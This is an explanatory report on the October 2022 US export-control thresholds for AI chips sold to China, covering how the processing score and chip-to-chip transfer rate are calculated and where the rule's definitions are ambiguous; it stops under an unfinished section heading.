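# The October 2022 US performance threshold for AI chip exports to China

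## What the rule controlled and why it needed a number

In October 2022 the United States began to require a license to export the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers such rules, applied the requirement to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of 4800 or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on.

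BIS added this test to the US export control list as a new entry, 3A090. The entry does not include any chip model names or the words "artificial intelligence."

### What an AI accelerator does

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. An AI accelerator is a chip built to do these multiplications quickly. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images on screens. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* describes a TPU as a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. A data-center GPU has the same two main parts.

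Matrix multiplication suits this kind of specialization because the arithmetic grows faster than the data. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations on n² numbers, so doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. The chip can therefore use each number it fetches in many operations, and designers can add many arithmetic units without leaving most of them idle.

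Engineers measure the speed of such a chip in tera operations per second (TOPS), or trillions of operations per second. When the operations use floating-point numbers, which the chip stores in a form of scientific notation, the unit is called TFLOPS.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. A chip can represent far more distinct values with 16 bits than with 8, but each operation needs more circuitry and moves more data. Many newer chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. How To Scale Your Model lists Google's TPU v5p at 459 trillion operations per second with 16 bits and 918 trillion with 8. The older TPU v3 performs 140 trillion with either. A quoted speed means little without the precision, and the rule's score includes both.

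### Why training uses many chips at once

Training sets a model's parameters by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the parameters after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model. A single training run takes far more computation than a single use of the model, and developers spread it over many accelerators. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on more than 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, and estimates for GPT-4 run to tens of thousands of the later A100. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts current training runs at hundreds of thousands of GPUs, typically for several months.

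*Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that ten thousand chips still carry out, in the abstract, the same computation that one chip would. One reason to use many chips is memory. The parameters of a model with 200 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each fill 400 gigabytes, and a TPU v4 chip has 32 gigabytes of fast memory. Spread over 32 chips, the parameters take up 12.5 gigabytes on each. Training needs more memory because the chips must also store intermediate results, the running records that the training method keeps, and a gradient for every parameter (a number that indicates which way to adjust it, and how strongly). The other reason is speed, since even a model that fits on a few chips trains sooner on many.

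Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different portion of the data, place successive layers of the model on different chips, or split a single matrix multiplication between chips. All of these methods require chips to exchange data. When each chip stores only a fraction of the model, the chips must synchronize parameters and gradients at every training step, as *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (2026) describes.

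Training speed therefore depends heavily on the links between chips. The standard connection inside a computer, PCIe, carries roughly 15 gigabytes per second for each TPU. A direct link between two TPU v5p chips carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia's counterpart is NVLink. Moving the 12.5-gigabyte share from the example above would take about 0.8 seconds over PCIe and 0.125 seconds over the direct TPU link, and a training run repeats such exchanges many times. If an exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, the arithmetic units sit idle, and adding chips no longer shortens the job in proportion. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that memory and communication limit performance more often than peak arithmetic speed does, and that link speed often determines whether developers can split a single model across devices at all.

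The 2022 test sets one threshold for how fast a training chip calculates and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### How a control list entry works

The Commerce Control List is the catalog of goods, software and technology for which exporters may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Each entry has a code. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, assemblies and components, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. The remaining digits distinguish entries and normally indicate the reason for control. Codes ending in 000 to 099 conventionally signal national security, but BIS placed 3A090 under "regional stability", with anti-terrorism as a second ground.

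An entry has four parts: a heading, the license requirements, any exceptions, and the list of items it covers. An exporter first checks the product against the technical description. If it matches, the exporter notes the reasons for control and looks up the destination in a table called the Country Chart, where an X means a license is required. For 3A090, the regional stability control refers directly to a section of the regulations that applies to China instead of using the table. Hong Kong had the same requirements as the mainland, but Macau did not. The anti-terrorism control added Iran, Syria and North Korea.

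None of these steps depended on the buyer's identity. A chip that matched the description needed a license for export to China whether the customer was a weapons laboratory, a university or a video-streaming company. The few exceptions were mainly for repairs and software updates to equipment that had reached its location lawfully, and for shipments by or to US government agencies. A seller could not avoid the requirement by putting the chip in a computer or circuit board, because a companion entry, 4A090, covered those products. The requirement also applied to chips that belonged elsewhere on the list, for instance because of their encryption functions.

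Other US controls depend on the customer or the use. The Entity List names particular organizations, and in the same rule BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list, including supercomputing centers and the surveillance company Dahua. BIS also created a control on supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit.

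Chips below the threshold were still subject to some controls. Those that reached at least 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second went into a separate entry, 3A991.p, which carried only the anti-terrorism control. An ordinary Chinese company could buy them without a license, but a seller who knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer still needed one.

### From military aims to a technical line

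BIS based the rule on concerns about how China might use the chips. It wrote in the rule that China was using advanced computing to make military decision making, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited weapons design, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance tools that the Chinese government used to track citizens without regard for human rights.

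Thea Kendler (2022), Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, repeated these concerns in her October 13 presentation, *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, and added disinformation campaigns. She also described a broader goal. In foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States would now try to maintain as large a lead as possible over competitors, rather than merely a relative advantage. That goal fits a control on every Chinese buyer much better than the specific military concerns do, because a lead in computing depends on a country's total capacity.

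A chip that helps to simulate a missile is physically the same as one that recommends videos, so military concerns alone don't justify restricting it. BIS also cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between the country's civilian and defense sectors. In explaining another part of the rule, which covers American help for Chinese chipmaking, BIS wrote that older controls generally applied only when a person knew that an activity would contribute to a prohibited use, and that military-civil fusion made this harder to know. Sellers of finished accelerators face the same difficulty. If sellers cannot tell where a chip will end up, a rule based on end use will miss many cases, and the alternative is to control the chip itself.

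A rule that controls the chip itself has to describe it clearly enough for exporters to tell which chips are covered. They have to decide this before shipping, usually without an official present, and face penalties if they get it wrong. A phrase like "advanced AI chip" would leave every manufacturer to decide what counts as advanced. A list of product names would be easy to apply, but it would be out of date at the next product launch, and a manufacturer could avoid it by changing a model number.

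Export control officials have long recognized this problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), through which a group of governments coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military applications), considers whether it is possible to make a "clear and objective specification of the item" when deciding what to list, a criterion that dates from 1994. The criterion did not bind BIS here, because the United States adopted the chip controls alone. But Kendler said BIS would seek multilateral controls on the new entries, and other governments could hardly copy a standard they could not measure.

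Defining the controls by AI would also have been difficult. The note to 3A090 covers graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors, reprogrammable chips and custom chips, among others, and many of these do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Someone submitted a question for the October 13 briefing about which AI parameters BIS had considered. Kendler replied that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters and were not tied to a definition of artificial intelligence.

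This makes the rule easy to apply, but the two numbers only approximate what officials cared about, so the rule can misclassify a chip. Because the numbers are published, chip designers also know exactly what limits they have to stay within.

### Dates, licenses and chips made abroad

BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, some weeks after letters to Nvidia and its competitor AMD had restricted their sales of certain chips to China. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on October 13. Parts of the rule that concerned chipmaking equipment took effect on October 7, and the chip controls followed on October 21. This was an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has had a chance to comment. BIS accepted comments until December 12.

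A license requirement is not formally a ban, but BIS announced that it would review applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would reject them by default unless the applicant made a case for approval. Kendler said that reviewers would consider the non-commercial uses of an item, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether China could get the item from other countries. BIS expected the requirements for advanced computing items to generate about 1,600 additional applications a year.

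It is less clear how BIS meant to treat American and allied companies with operations in China. Kendler said their applications would get case-by-case review under all the new controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini read the rule the same way for 3A090 chips in its client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). But the regulation's exception to the presumption of denial mentions only "semiconductor manufacturing items", such as chipmaking equipment, and a finished accelerator does not obviously belong in that category. The sources agree that denial was the default for Chinese-owned buyers.

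BIS made one temporary allowance for supply chains. Until April 7, 2023, companies headquartered outside China and certain other countries could keep sending covered chips to China for assembly, testing and similar work if the final customers were elsewhere.

A control on exports from American soil alone would have missed most of the trade. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes, so a chip can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China without ever entering the United States. BIS dealt with this through a "foreign direct product rule", which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A foreign-made chip came under the 2022 controls if it met three conditions:

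- It met the performance test in 3A090.
- It was the direct product of specified US software or technology, or it came from a plant that was itself such a product, or whose major equipment was.
- The seller knew that the chip, or a device containing it, was going to China.

The second condition applied very widely because American design software and manufacturing equipment are so common in advanced chipmaking. The rule also covered Chinese designs. If a company headquartered in China used US software to develop a chip above the threshold and wanted a foreign factory to produce it, sending the production technology out of China required a US license. BIS justified this by citing earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese organizations had supported the country's military modernization.

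## How the processing score is calculated

A chip's processing score takes in all of its processing units:

score = sum over all units of (TOPS × bit length)

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4800, the threshold in 3A090. The formula had no name in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the entry and named the reworked formula "total processing performance", or TPP.

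To apply the formula, an exporter must know which parts of the chip to include, what counts as one operation, which published speed to use, and how many bits an operation has. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed these points in four numbered paragraphs, 3A090.a.1 to a.4, and five technical notes.

### The four paragraphs

Paragraph a.1 covers GPUs and other digital processors that execute machine instructions, the basic commands into which a computer translates a program. The exporter multiplies the speed of each processing unit by its bit length and adds the results. A total of 4800 or more meets the processing threshold.

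Paragraph a.2 applies the same arithmetic to digital circuits that calculate without executing instructions. In such a chip, data might flow through a fixed grid of multipliers whose wiring determines what happens at each step. BIS calls the building blocks "primitive computational units" and defines them as anything that takes in one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs, with or without adjustable weights (numbers by which the unit multiplies its inputs). The examples in the notes range from ordinary floating-point units to circuits that compute with light or with memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance. BIS evidently wanted the entry to cover future accelerators designed very differently from GPUs.

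Many conventional processors also contain such building blocks. Nvidia GPUs, for example, have matrix units called tensor cores. These consist of multiply-accumulate circuits, which are on BIS's list of examples. Paragraph a.2 therefore excludes any unit that already contributes to the instruction-based score. Without this exclusion, an exporter could count the same circuits twice and double the score of every GPU.

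Paragraph a.3 covers analog chips and chips whose memory cells hold more than two levels. An analog voltage has no bit length, so BIS assigned a length of 8 bits, and the exporter multiplies TOPS by 8. Such a chip reaches 4800 at 600 TOPS, whatever its real accuracy. The multiplier is correct for cells that can hold 256 distinct levels, which carry 8 bits of information. Cells with 16 levels carry only 4 bits, so the multiplier gives the chip twice the score that its actual bit length would.

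Paragraph a.4 adds the three results together. For example, a chip might score 3000 from its instruction-executing processors, 1000 from fixed digital circuits, and 800 from an analog section that performs 100 TOPS. The total is 4800, so the chip meets the threshold even though no single part does. A designer therefore can't avoid the threshold just by splitting the arithmetic among different types of circuit.

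### What counts as one operation

In its notes, BIS tells exporters to count the individual calculations on single numbers (the "scalar constituents") within vector, matrix and tensor operations, rather than counting a whole instruction as one operation. For example, one tensor core instruction on the A100, Nvidia's leading data-center GPU of 2020, carries out 2,048 multiply-accumulates (Krashinsky and Giroux, *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere Architecture*, 2020). In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total.

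*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that chipmakers normally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. By that convention, the A100 instruction contains 4,096 operations. The 2022 notes don't include the convention, but counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation would halve every score.

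BIS wrote a separate counting rule for primitive computational units. A unit performs 2N−1 operations each time it updates an output based on N inputs. This is exactly the number of multiplications and additions in a weighted sum of N inputs. For example, an artificial neuron that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds the products does three multiplications and two additions, or 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 operations.

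But BIS also counts each modifiable weight stored in the unit as an input, so the same neuron has six inputs, three numbers and three weights, and the formula gives 2 × 6 − 1 = 11 operations. If the manufacturer had fixed the weights permanently in the circuit, they would not count and the formula would give five again. A multiply-accumulate unit that stores one weight and takes in a data value and a running total has N = 3, so it performs five operations under BIS's rule, while the industry counts two. BIS may have intended N to count pairs of numbers and weights, but it did not state this in the rule.

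The difference would matter most for analog designs. For example, in an analog array with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and an adjustable weight at every crossing, each output depends on 256 inputs and 256 weights, so N is 512 and each update counts as 1,023 operations. The 256 outputs together count as 261,888 operations per pass. At 100 million passes per second, the array performs 26.2 TOPS and scores about 210. A chip would need 23 of these arrays to meet the threshold, compared with 46 under the ordinary count of multiplications and additions.

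Exporters complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the calculation was vague. One commenter said it relied on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently. Another pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent calculating capability, because the customer decides what circuits to configure on them. A third asked about a phrase in the notes that includes "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, which could describe nearly any data processing, including what a network router does. BIS replied in 2023 that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. It based that answer on where routers belong in the control list and did not narrow the meaning of "operations".

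### Which speed to use

Most exporters never have to count operations themselves, because chipmakers publish speeds. They publish many speeds for different number formats and conditions, so BIS set four conventions for choosing among them.

One way to measure a chip's operations per second is to use the theoretical maximum, with all processing elements running simultaneously. The A100's best-known figure, 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, is a theoretical maximum. The chip has 108 processor blocks with four tensor cores each, and each tensor core can complete 256 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. That comes to 110,592 multiply-accumulates, or 221,184 operations, per cycle. At about 1.41 billion cycles per second, the total is 312 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA notes that its published figures assume the boost clock, the higher speed a GPU reaches when power and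 temperature permit.

The score uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which depends only on its design. No real program reaches that speed, because none keeps every unit busy on every cycle. But if BIS had asked for measured speed, manufacturers could have argued about which program to run, and a seller could have chosen one that ran slowly on the chip to lower its score.

It isn't clear from the phrase "all processing elements" whether an exporter should add the score of the A100's ordinary arithmetic units to that of its tensor cores. The ordinary units perform 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations per second, worth 624 points. Nvidia lists the two speeds separately and gives no combined figure. The A100 exceeds 4,800 points either way, but a chip with 4,500 points from its matrix units and 600 from its ordinary units would exceed the threshold only if the two scores were added.

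Another convention is to assume the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A company therefore can't report a lower speed to the government than it advertises to customers. The convention also helps distributors and computer makers, who did not design the chip and may have only the brochure. BIS did not say what to do if a brochure understates what the chip can do. The sensible reading is that the theoretical maximum still applies and that the brochure is a quick way to find it.

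When a chip supports several precisions, the exporter has to use whichever gives the highest score. The A100 performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its ordinary units, which gives a score of 621. Without this rule, Nvidia could have used that score to classify the chip as far below the threshold.

The last convention works in the manufacturer's favor. Many accelerators have one speed for ordinary (dense) matrices and a higher one for sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero. Nvidia's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four consecutive values. The hardware stores only the remaining values and their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. This halves the time needed, so Nvidia advertises 624 TFLOPS at 16 bits as well as 312. The chip does no more arithmetic per second than it does with dense matrices, and Nvidia labels the doubled figures "effective"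 speeds in the table on its developer site.

BIS told exporters to use the dense value. Under the brochure convention alone, they would have had to use the sparse value, and the A100 would have scored 9,984. A chip with half the A100's dense speed and the same sparsity feature would have scored 4,992 and been subject to the controls. The dense value is also a better guide to training performance. NVIDIA (2021) says in its A100 datasheet that sparsity "more readily benefits" inference, though it can also speed up training. To use the feature, developers generally take a trained model, remove the smallest weights in the required pattern and adjust the rest.

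### The A100, line by line

The datasheet contains everything needed to calculate the A100's score. The table below uses the dense speeds and the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

| Number format | Bits | Trillion operations per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, ordinary units | 64 | 9.7 | 621 |
| 64-bit floating point, tensor cores | 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
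| 32-bit floating point, ordinary units | 32 | 19.5 | 624 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 19 or 32 | 156 | 2,964 or 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point, tensor cores | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer, tensor cores | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer, tensor cores | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |

The highest score is 4,992, which is 4 percent above the threshold. The chip reaches it at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Krashinsky and Giroux also list a single-bit mode, absent from the datasheet, in which the tensor cores perform 4,992 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that rate by a bit length of 1 gives the same score.

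The score stays the same across number formats because of the way Nvidia built the tensor cores. Each time the numbers become half as long, the hardware processes twice as many of them, or, as Krashinsky and Giroux put it, "TOPS track operand width". The score in effect measures how many bits of input the arithmetic units can process each second.

A plain limit on TOPS would have been much easier to evade. If BIS had set the limit at 600 TOPS regardless of precision, the A100 would have exceeded it at 8 bits and 4 bits but not at 16. Nvidia could have disabled the two shorter formats, reducing the chip's top speed to 312 TOPS, and sold a chip that trained models at 16 bits as fast as before. Removing those formats does not lower the weighted score. Nvidia dropped the 4-bit figure from a later version of its datasheet, and the A100's score stayed at 4,992 because the 16-bit and 8-bit figures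 were still listed.

The 8 TOPS limit in the same 2022 rule's lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, does not adjust for bit length. A small chip that performs 3 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 6 trillion at 8 bits and 12 trillion at 4 bits meets that limit only because of its 4-bit mode. Its weighted score would be 48 in all three modes.

### Where weighting by bit length fails

The weighting gives the A100 the same score for numbers from 16 bits down to 1 bit, but not for longer numbers. A 16-bit number is a quarter as long as a 64-bit number, but the A100's tensor cores are 16 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at 312 trillion operations per second compared with 19.5 trillion. The 64-bit score is therefore a quarter of the 16-bit score.

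Part of the reason is that a multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so weighting by length alone gives too little credit for long numbers. Another is that Nvidia has prioritized speed on shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of its top data-center GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years, while 64-bit speed took at least two years to double.

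This does not affect the A100's classification, because the highest score counts. It would affect a processor designed mainly for scientific simulation, which relies on 64-bit arithmetic. Such a chip would need 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second to reach 4800, nearly four times what the A100 can do. Weapons simulation was one of BIS's stated concerns, but the separate supercomputer control is better suited to it than 3A090 because its limits are set for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

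TF32 causes a different problem because the length of its numbers is unclear. Nvidia introduced the format so that programs written for 32-bit numbers could use the tensor cores without changes. Before multiplying, the hardware shortens each 32-bit value to 19 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and ten for the digits. It then adds up the products in 32 bits. The A100 scores 2,964 in this format if the length is taken as 19 bits, and 4,992 if it is taken as 32. The A100 is controlled either way because of its other formats, but a chip that had only TF32 at this speed would be controlled only if the length were taken as 32 bits.

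Not all chips double their speed when precision halves. Google's TPU v4 has a peak of 275 trillion operations per second at either 16 or 8 bits, so its score is 4,400 at 16 bits and 2,200 at 8 bits. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF, 2021) list 16-bit floating point as the only format for the tensor cores in Nvidia's older V100. Scores can also differ between formats with the same number of bits. Outside its tensor cores, the A100 runs at 78 trillion operations per second in standard 16-bit floating point but only 39 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit format with less precision but a wider range.

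For chips like the TPU v4, taking the highest score gives a reasonable result, since it comes from the 16-bit figure that matters for training. The convention is harder to defend for chips that specialize in short numbers. An accelerator that performs 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second and has no 16-bit mode scores 4800, the same as one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. Krashinsky and Giroux class the A100's integer formats as "inference data types". A chip built to run finished models can therefore get the same score as a chip that can train new ones.

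### The length of an operation with two lengths

The calculation for the A100 used the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, but the technical notes define bit length as "the highest bit length of any input or output of that operation". The two often differ for AI chips.

A tensor core usually multiplies short numbers and keeps the running total in a longer format. A matrix multiplication may add thousands of products, and rounding the total to 16 bits after each one would let small errors build up. The A100's usual mode multiplies 16-bit numbers and accumulates in 32 bits. If a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation, its longest input or output is the 32-bit total, and the exporter should multiply 312 by 32 instead of 16. The table below applies both methods to the speeds that Krashinsky and Giroux give.

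| Numbers multiplied | Running total | Trillion operations per second | Score by length of numbers multiplied | Score by longest input or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 32-bit | 312 | 4,992 | 9,984 |
| 8-bit integer | 32-bit | 624 | 4,992 | 19,968 |
| 4-bit integer | 32-bit | 1,248 | 4,992 | 39,936 |
| Single bit | 32-bit | 4,992 | 4,992 | 159,744 |

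Taken literally, the definition defeats the purpose of the weighting, which was to keep the score constant across precisions. The score instead doubles each time the input length halves, because the speed rises while the total stays at 32 bits. Exporters must use the highest value, so the A100's official score would be 159,744, which comes from a single-bit mode that has little to do with training large models.

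A result in between is also possible. The notes base the score on individual scalar operations, and a multiply-accumulate contains two, a multiplication and an addition. If half of the 312 trillion operations are 16-bit multiplications and half are 32-bit additions, the score is 156 × 16 plus 156 × 32, or 7,488. This assumes that the product counts as 16 bits long, which is debatable because the hardware may keep more digits before adding.

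In the same note, BIS gives the example that a chip can meet the threshold with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. These numbers fit the simpler method, since 600 × 8 and 300 × 16 both equal 4800. Under the literal definition with 32-bit totals, a chip would reach 4800 at only 150 trillion operations per second in either format.

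The example does not quite settle the matter, because it gives no length for the running total. The literal reading, that "at 16 bits" means 16 bits throughout, remains possible because the A100 has such a mode. It is much harder to defend for the 8-bit half of the example. The product of two 8-bit integers can take up 16 bits before the chip adds anything to it, and every integer mode that Krashinsky and Giroux list for the A100 accumulates in 32. An accelerator that multiplied and accumulated entirely in 8 bits would be of little use for neural networks. The 600-TOPS figure makes sense only if BIS was thinking of the numbers being multiplied.

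Kendler's October 13 briefing supports the same reading. She gave the threshold as "300 TOPS at 16 bits" and said BIS had designed the measures to apply only to the most advanced chips in existence. A processing threshold that a chip could reach at a quarter of the A100's 8-bit speed would not fit that description.

It is unclear why BIS mentioned outputs. It may have wanted to stop designers from labeling a calculation by the bit length of its shortest component, and the wording does have that effect for TF32. The numbers enter and leave as 32-bit values, so the score is 4,992 even though the multipliers handle only 19 bits.

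Exporters had to wait for official guidance on the calculation. At the briefing, someone asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a technical contact who could clarify the new terms, and Kendler replied that questions about terms should go into the written comments on the rule. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted on October 28, did not explain how to calculate TOPS or bit length, and neither did the version updated on January 25, 2023. Both covered matters such as the meaning of a chip fabrication "facility" and the duties of American staff.

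The ambiguity mattered for chips with roughly half to all of the A100's speed. The A100 itself scored above 4,800 by every method. A chip that performed 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit totals scored 3,200 by the method in BIS's example and 6,400 by the definition in the same note. If the chip also met the data transfer condition, its seller had to choose which reading to follow, and only the definition required a license for export to China.

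In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with commenters that TOPS could be calculated in more than one way and that the original notes did not ensure a consistent result. It had considered publishing a practitioner's guide, but after consulting its technical advisory committee for information systems, it rewrote the notes instead. For multiply-accumulates, the revised notes based bit length on the inputs to the multiplication.

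## The second condition: how fast a chip exchanges data

A chip with a processing score of 4800 or more needed a license for China only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this speed the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". It is the total amount of data the chip can send and receive per second over all its connections, except those to volatile memory. Volatile memory, which includes the fast working memory beside a GPU, loses its contents when the power goes off.

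### What the rate includes

The A100 has twelve NVLink connections. According to the ALCF slides, each carries 25 GB/s in and 25 GB/s out, for a total of 12 × (25 + 25) = 600 GB/s. NVIDIA uses the same total in its presentation of the DGX A100, a computer with eight of these chips, and labels it bidirectional. The chip reaches this total only when it sends and receives at its maximum of 300 GB/s in each direction. Other published speeds may count one direction or both, so comparing them with the threshold requires knowing which convention the manufacturer used. The direct link between two TPU v5p chips carries 100 GB/s in each direction, which counts as 200 GB/s when both are added.

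Besides NVLink, the A100 has a PCIe link to the rest of the computer, which NVIDIA rates at 64 GB/s, or 32 each way. The rule covers "all inputs and outputs", so this link counts too and brings the total to 664 GB/s. The datasheet lists the two speeds separately and gives no total, so the exporter has to add them. The A100 meets the condition with NVLink alone, but the extra 64 GB/s matters to anyone designing a slower version. Removing one NVLink connection leaves 550 + 64 = 614 GB/s, which still meets the condition, so the designer would have to remove two to fall below the threshold, at 564 GB/s.

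The sum includes traffic with any integrated circuit except volatile memory, such as another GPU, a switch, a network card or the computer's main processor. BIS weighted all this traffic equally, although a fast link to another GPU helps training much more than an equally fast link to a storage drive.

The test needs the exception for volatile memory in order to measure how well a chip can work with other chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its compute units. On the A100, this is between 1,555 and 2,039 GB/s, depending on the version. If BIS had included it, the A100 would have passed 600 GB/s on memory traffic alone. A similar chip with no fast links to other chips would have passed too, so the condition would have done almost nothing to distinguish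 between them.

The 2022 test did not include memory speed, even though slow memory can leave a chip's arithmetic units idle. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its review policy for some chips going to China, it set a separate memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s.

BIS applied the condition to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the rate. Some chips have no fixed rate because the customer configures their circuits after buying them. For these, the exporter must use the highest rate the customer could configure. The wording also prevents a manufacturer from selling a 600 GB/s chip with a software setting that limits it to 400, since the buyer could reverse the setting. Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800, a 400 GB/s version of the A100 for China, "cannot be programmed to exceed"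 the test. Grammatically, BIS's phrase also applies to the processing score. On that reading, a chip sold at a reduced clock speed would still have to be scored at full speed if the buyer could restore it.

### Where the definition left room for argument

The Chinese company Biren had to calculate this rate for its BR100, an accelerator well above the processing threshold. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reconstructs the calculation. The BR100 had eight links to other GPUs at 64 GB/s each, plus 128 GB/s over another type of connection called CXL, for a total of 640 GB/s. Biren then cut the number of GPU links in its specification to seven, which lowered the total to 576 GB/s. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022) reports the same two totals and quotes a senior Biren engineer, who told the Financial Times there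 were "several ways" to calculate the rate.

It was unclear what counted as a single integrated circuit. The BR100 is a package of two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined by an 896 GB/s link. If the circuit is the whole package, that link is internal and does not count. If each die is a circuit, the link alone exceeds the threshold, and removing a GPU link would not bring the chip below it. SemiAnalysis noted that BIS had not specified which definition applied or how to treat a link that is physically present but inactive. A link that the factory permanently disconnects is presumably not something the chip is "programmable to have", but SemiAnalysis argued that the US government could not check whether Biren's eighth link was really disabled.

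The brochure convention also applied to the transfer rate, but BIS did not tell exporters to calculate a theoretical maximum as well, as it had for TOPS. A company that lowered its published figure therefore lowered the number that a distributor would look up. The better reading is that a chip with eight working links still "has" the higher rate even if the brochure lists a lower one, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it does.

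A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define the data transfer rate and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was keeping the parameter and had rewritten the technical notes to make it clearer. The reply is puzzling because the revised entry described in the same document was based only on total processing performance and performance density, which is total processing performance divided by chip area.

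### What chips exchange during training

How much data chips exchange, and how urgently, depends on how developers divide the work among them.

If every chip has its own copy of the model and works on different training data, each one calculates a different set of gradients. The chips have to average these before they update the parameters, or the copies would become different. There is one gradient per parameter, so the amount of data the chips exchange depends on the size of the model and not on how much training data each chip processed.

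If the chips hold successive layers instead, each chip passes its results to the next and receives gradients back. These transfers are fairly small because they happen only at the boundaries between groups of layers.

Splitting a single matrix multiplication across chips places the greatest demands on the connections between them. Each chip computes only a partial result, and the chips must add these results together before any of them can continue. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the usual method needs four of these additions per layer in each training step.

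### Averaging gradients across eight chips

Suppose eight chips each have a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters and store each gradient in two bytes. Each chip then has 20 GB of gradients to average with those of the other chips. The simplest approach would be for each chip to send all its gradients to the other seven, a total of 140 GB per chip. A method called ring all-reduce cuts this to 35 GB.

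The chips form a ring, and each divides its gradients into eight blocks of 2.5 GB. In the first round, every chip sends one block to its neighbor, which adds the numbers to its own version of that block. In the next round, the neighbor passes the sum along. After seven rounds, each chip has the complete total for one block. The chips then pass the finished blocks around the ring for another seven rounds, until every chip has all eight. By then, each chip has sent 14 blocks, or 35 GB, and received the same amount.

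For n chips and a set of gradients of size S, the amount that each chip sends is:

2 × (n − 1) / n × S

This approaches 2S as n grows, so even with thousands of chips in the ring, each one would send no more than 40 GB. The time depends on the speed in one direction, which is half of the figure that BIS used:

| Connection | Total rate (GB/s) | Rate each way (GB/s) | Time to send 35 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
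| NVLink on the A100 | 600 | 300 | 0.12 seconds |
| NVLink cut by a third | 400 | 200 | 0.18 seconds |
| PCIe on the A100 | 64 | 32 | 1.1 seconds |

These are minimum times because they assume that the links run at full speed throughout and that starting each transfer takes no time. A training run can repeat the exchange hundreds of thousands of times.

### When the exchange costs no time

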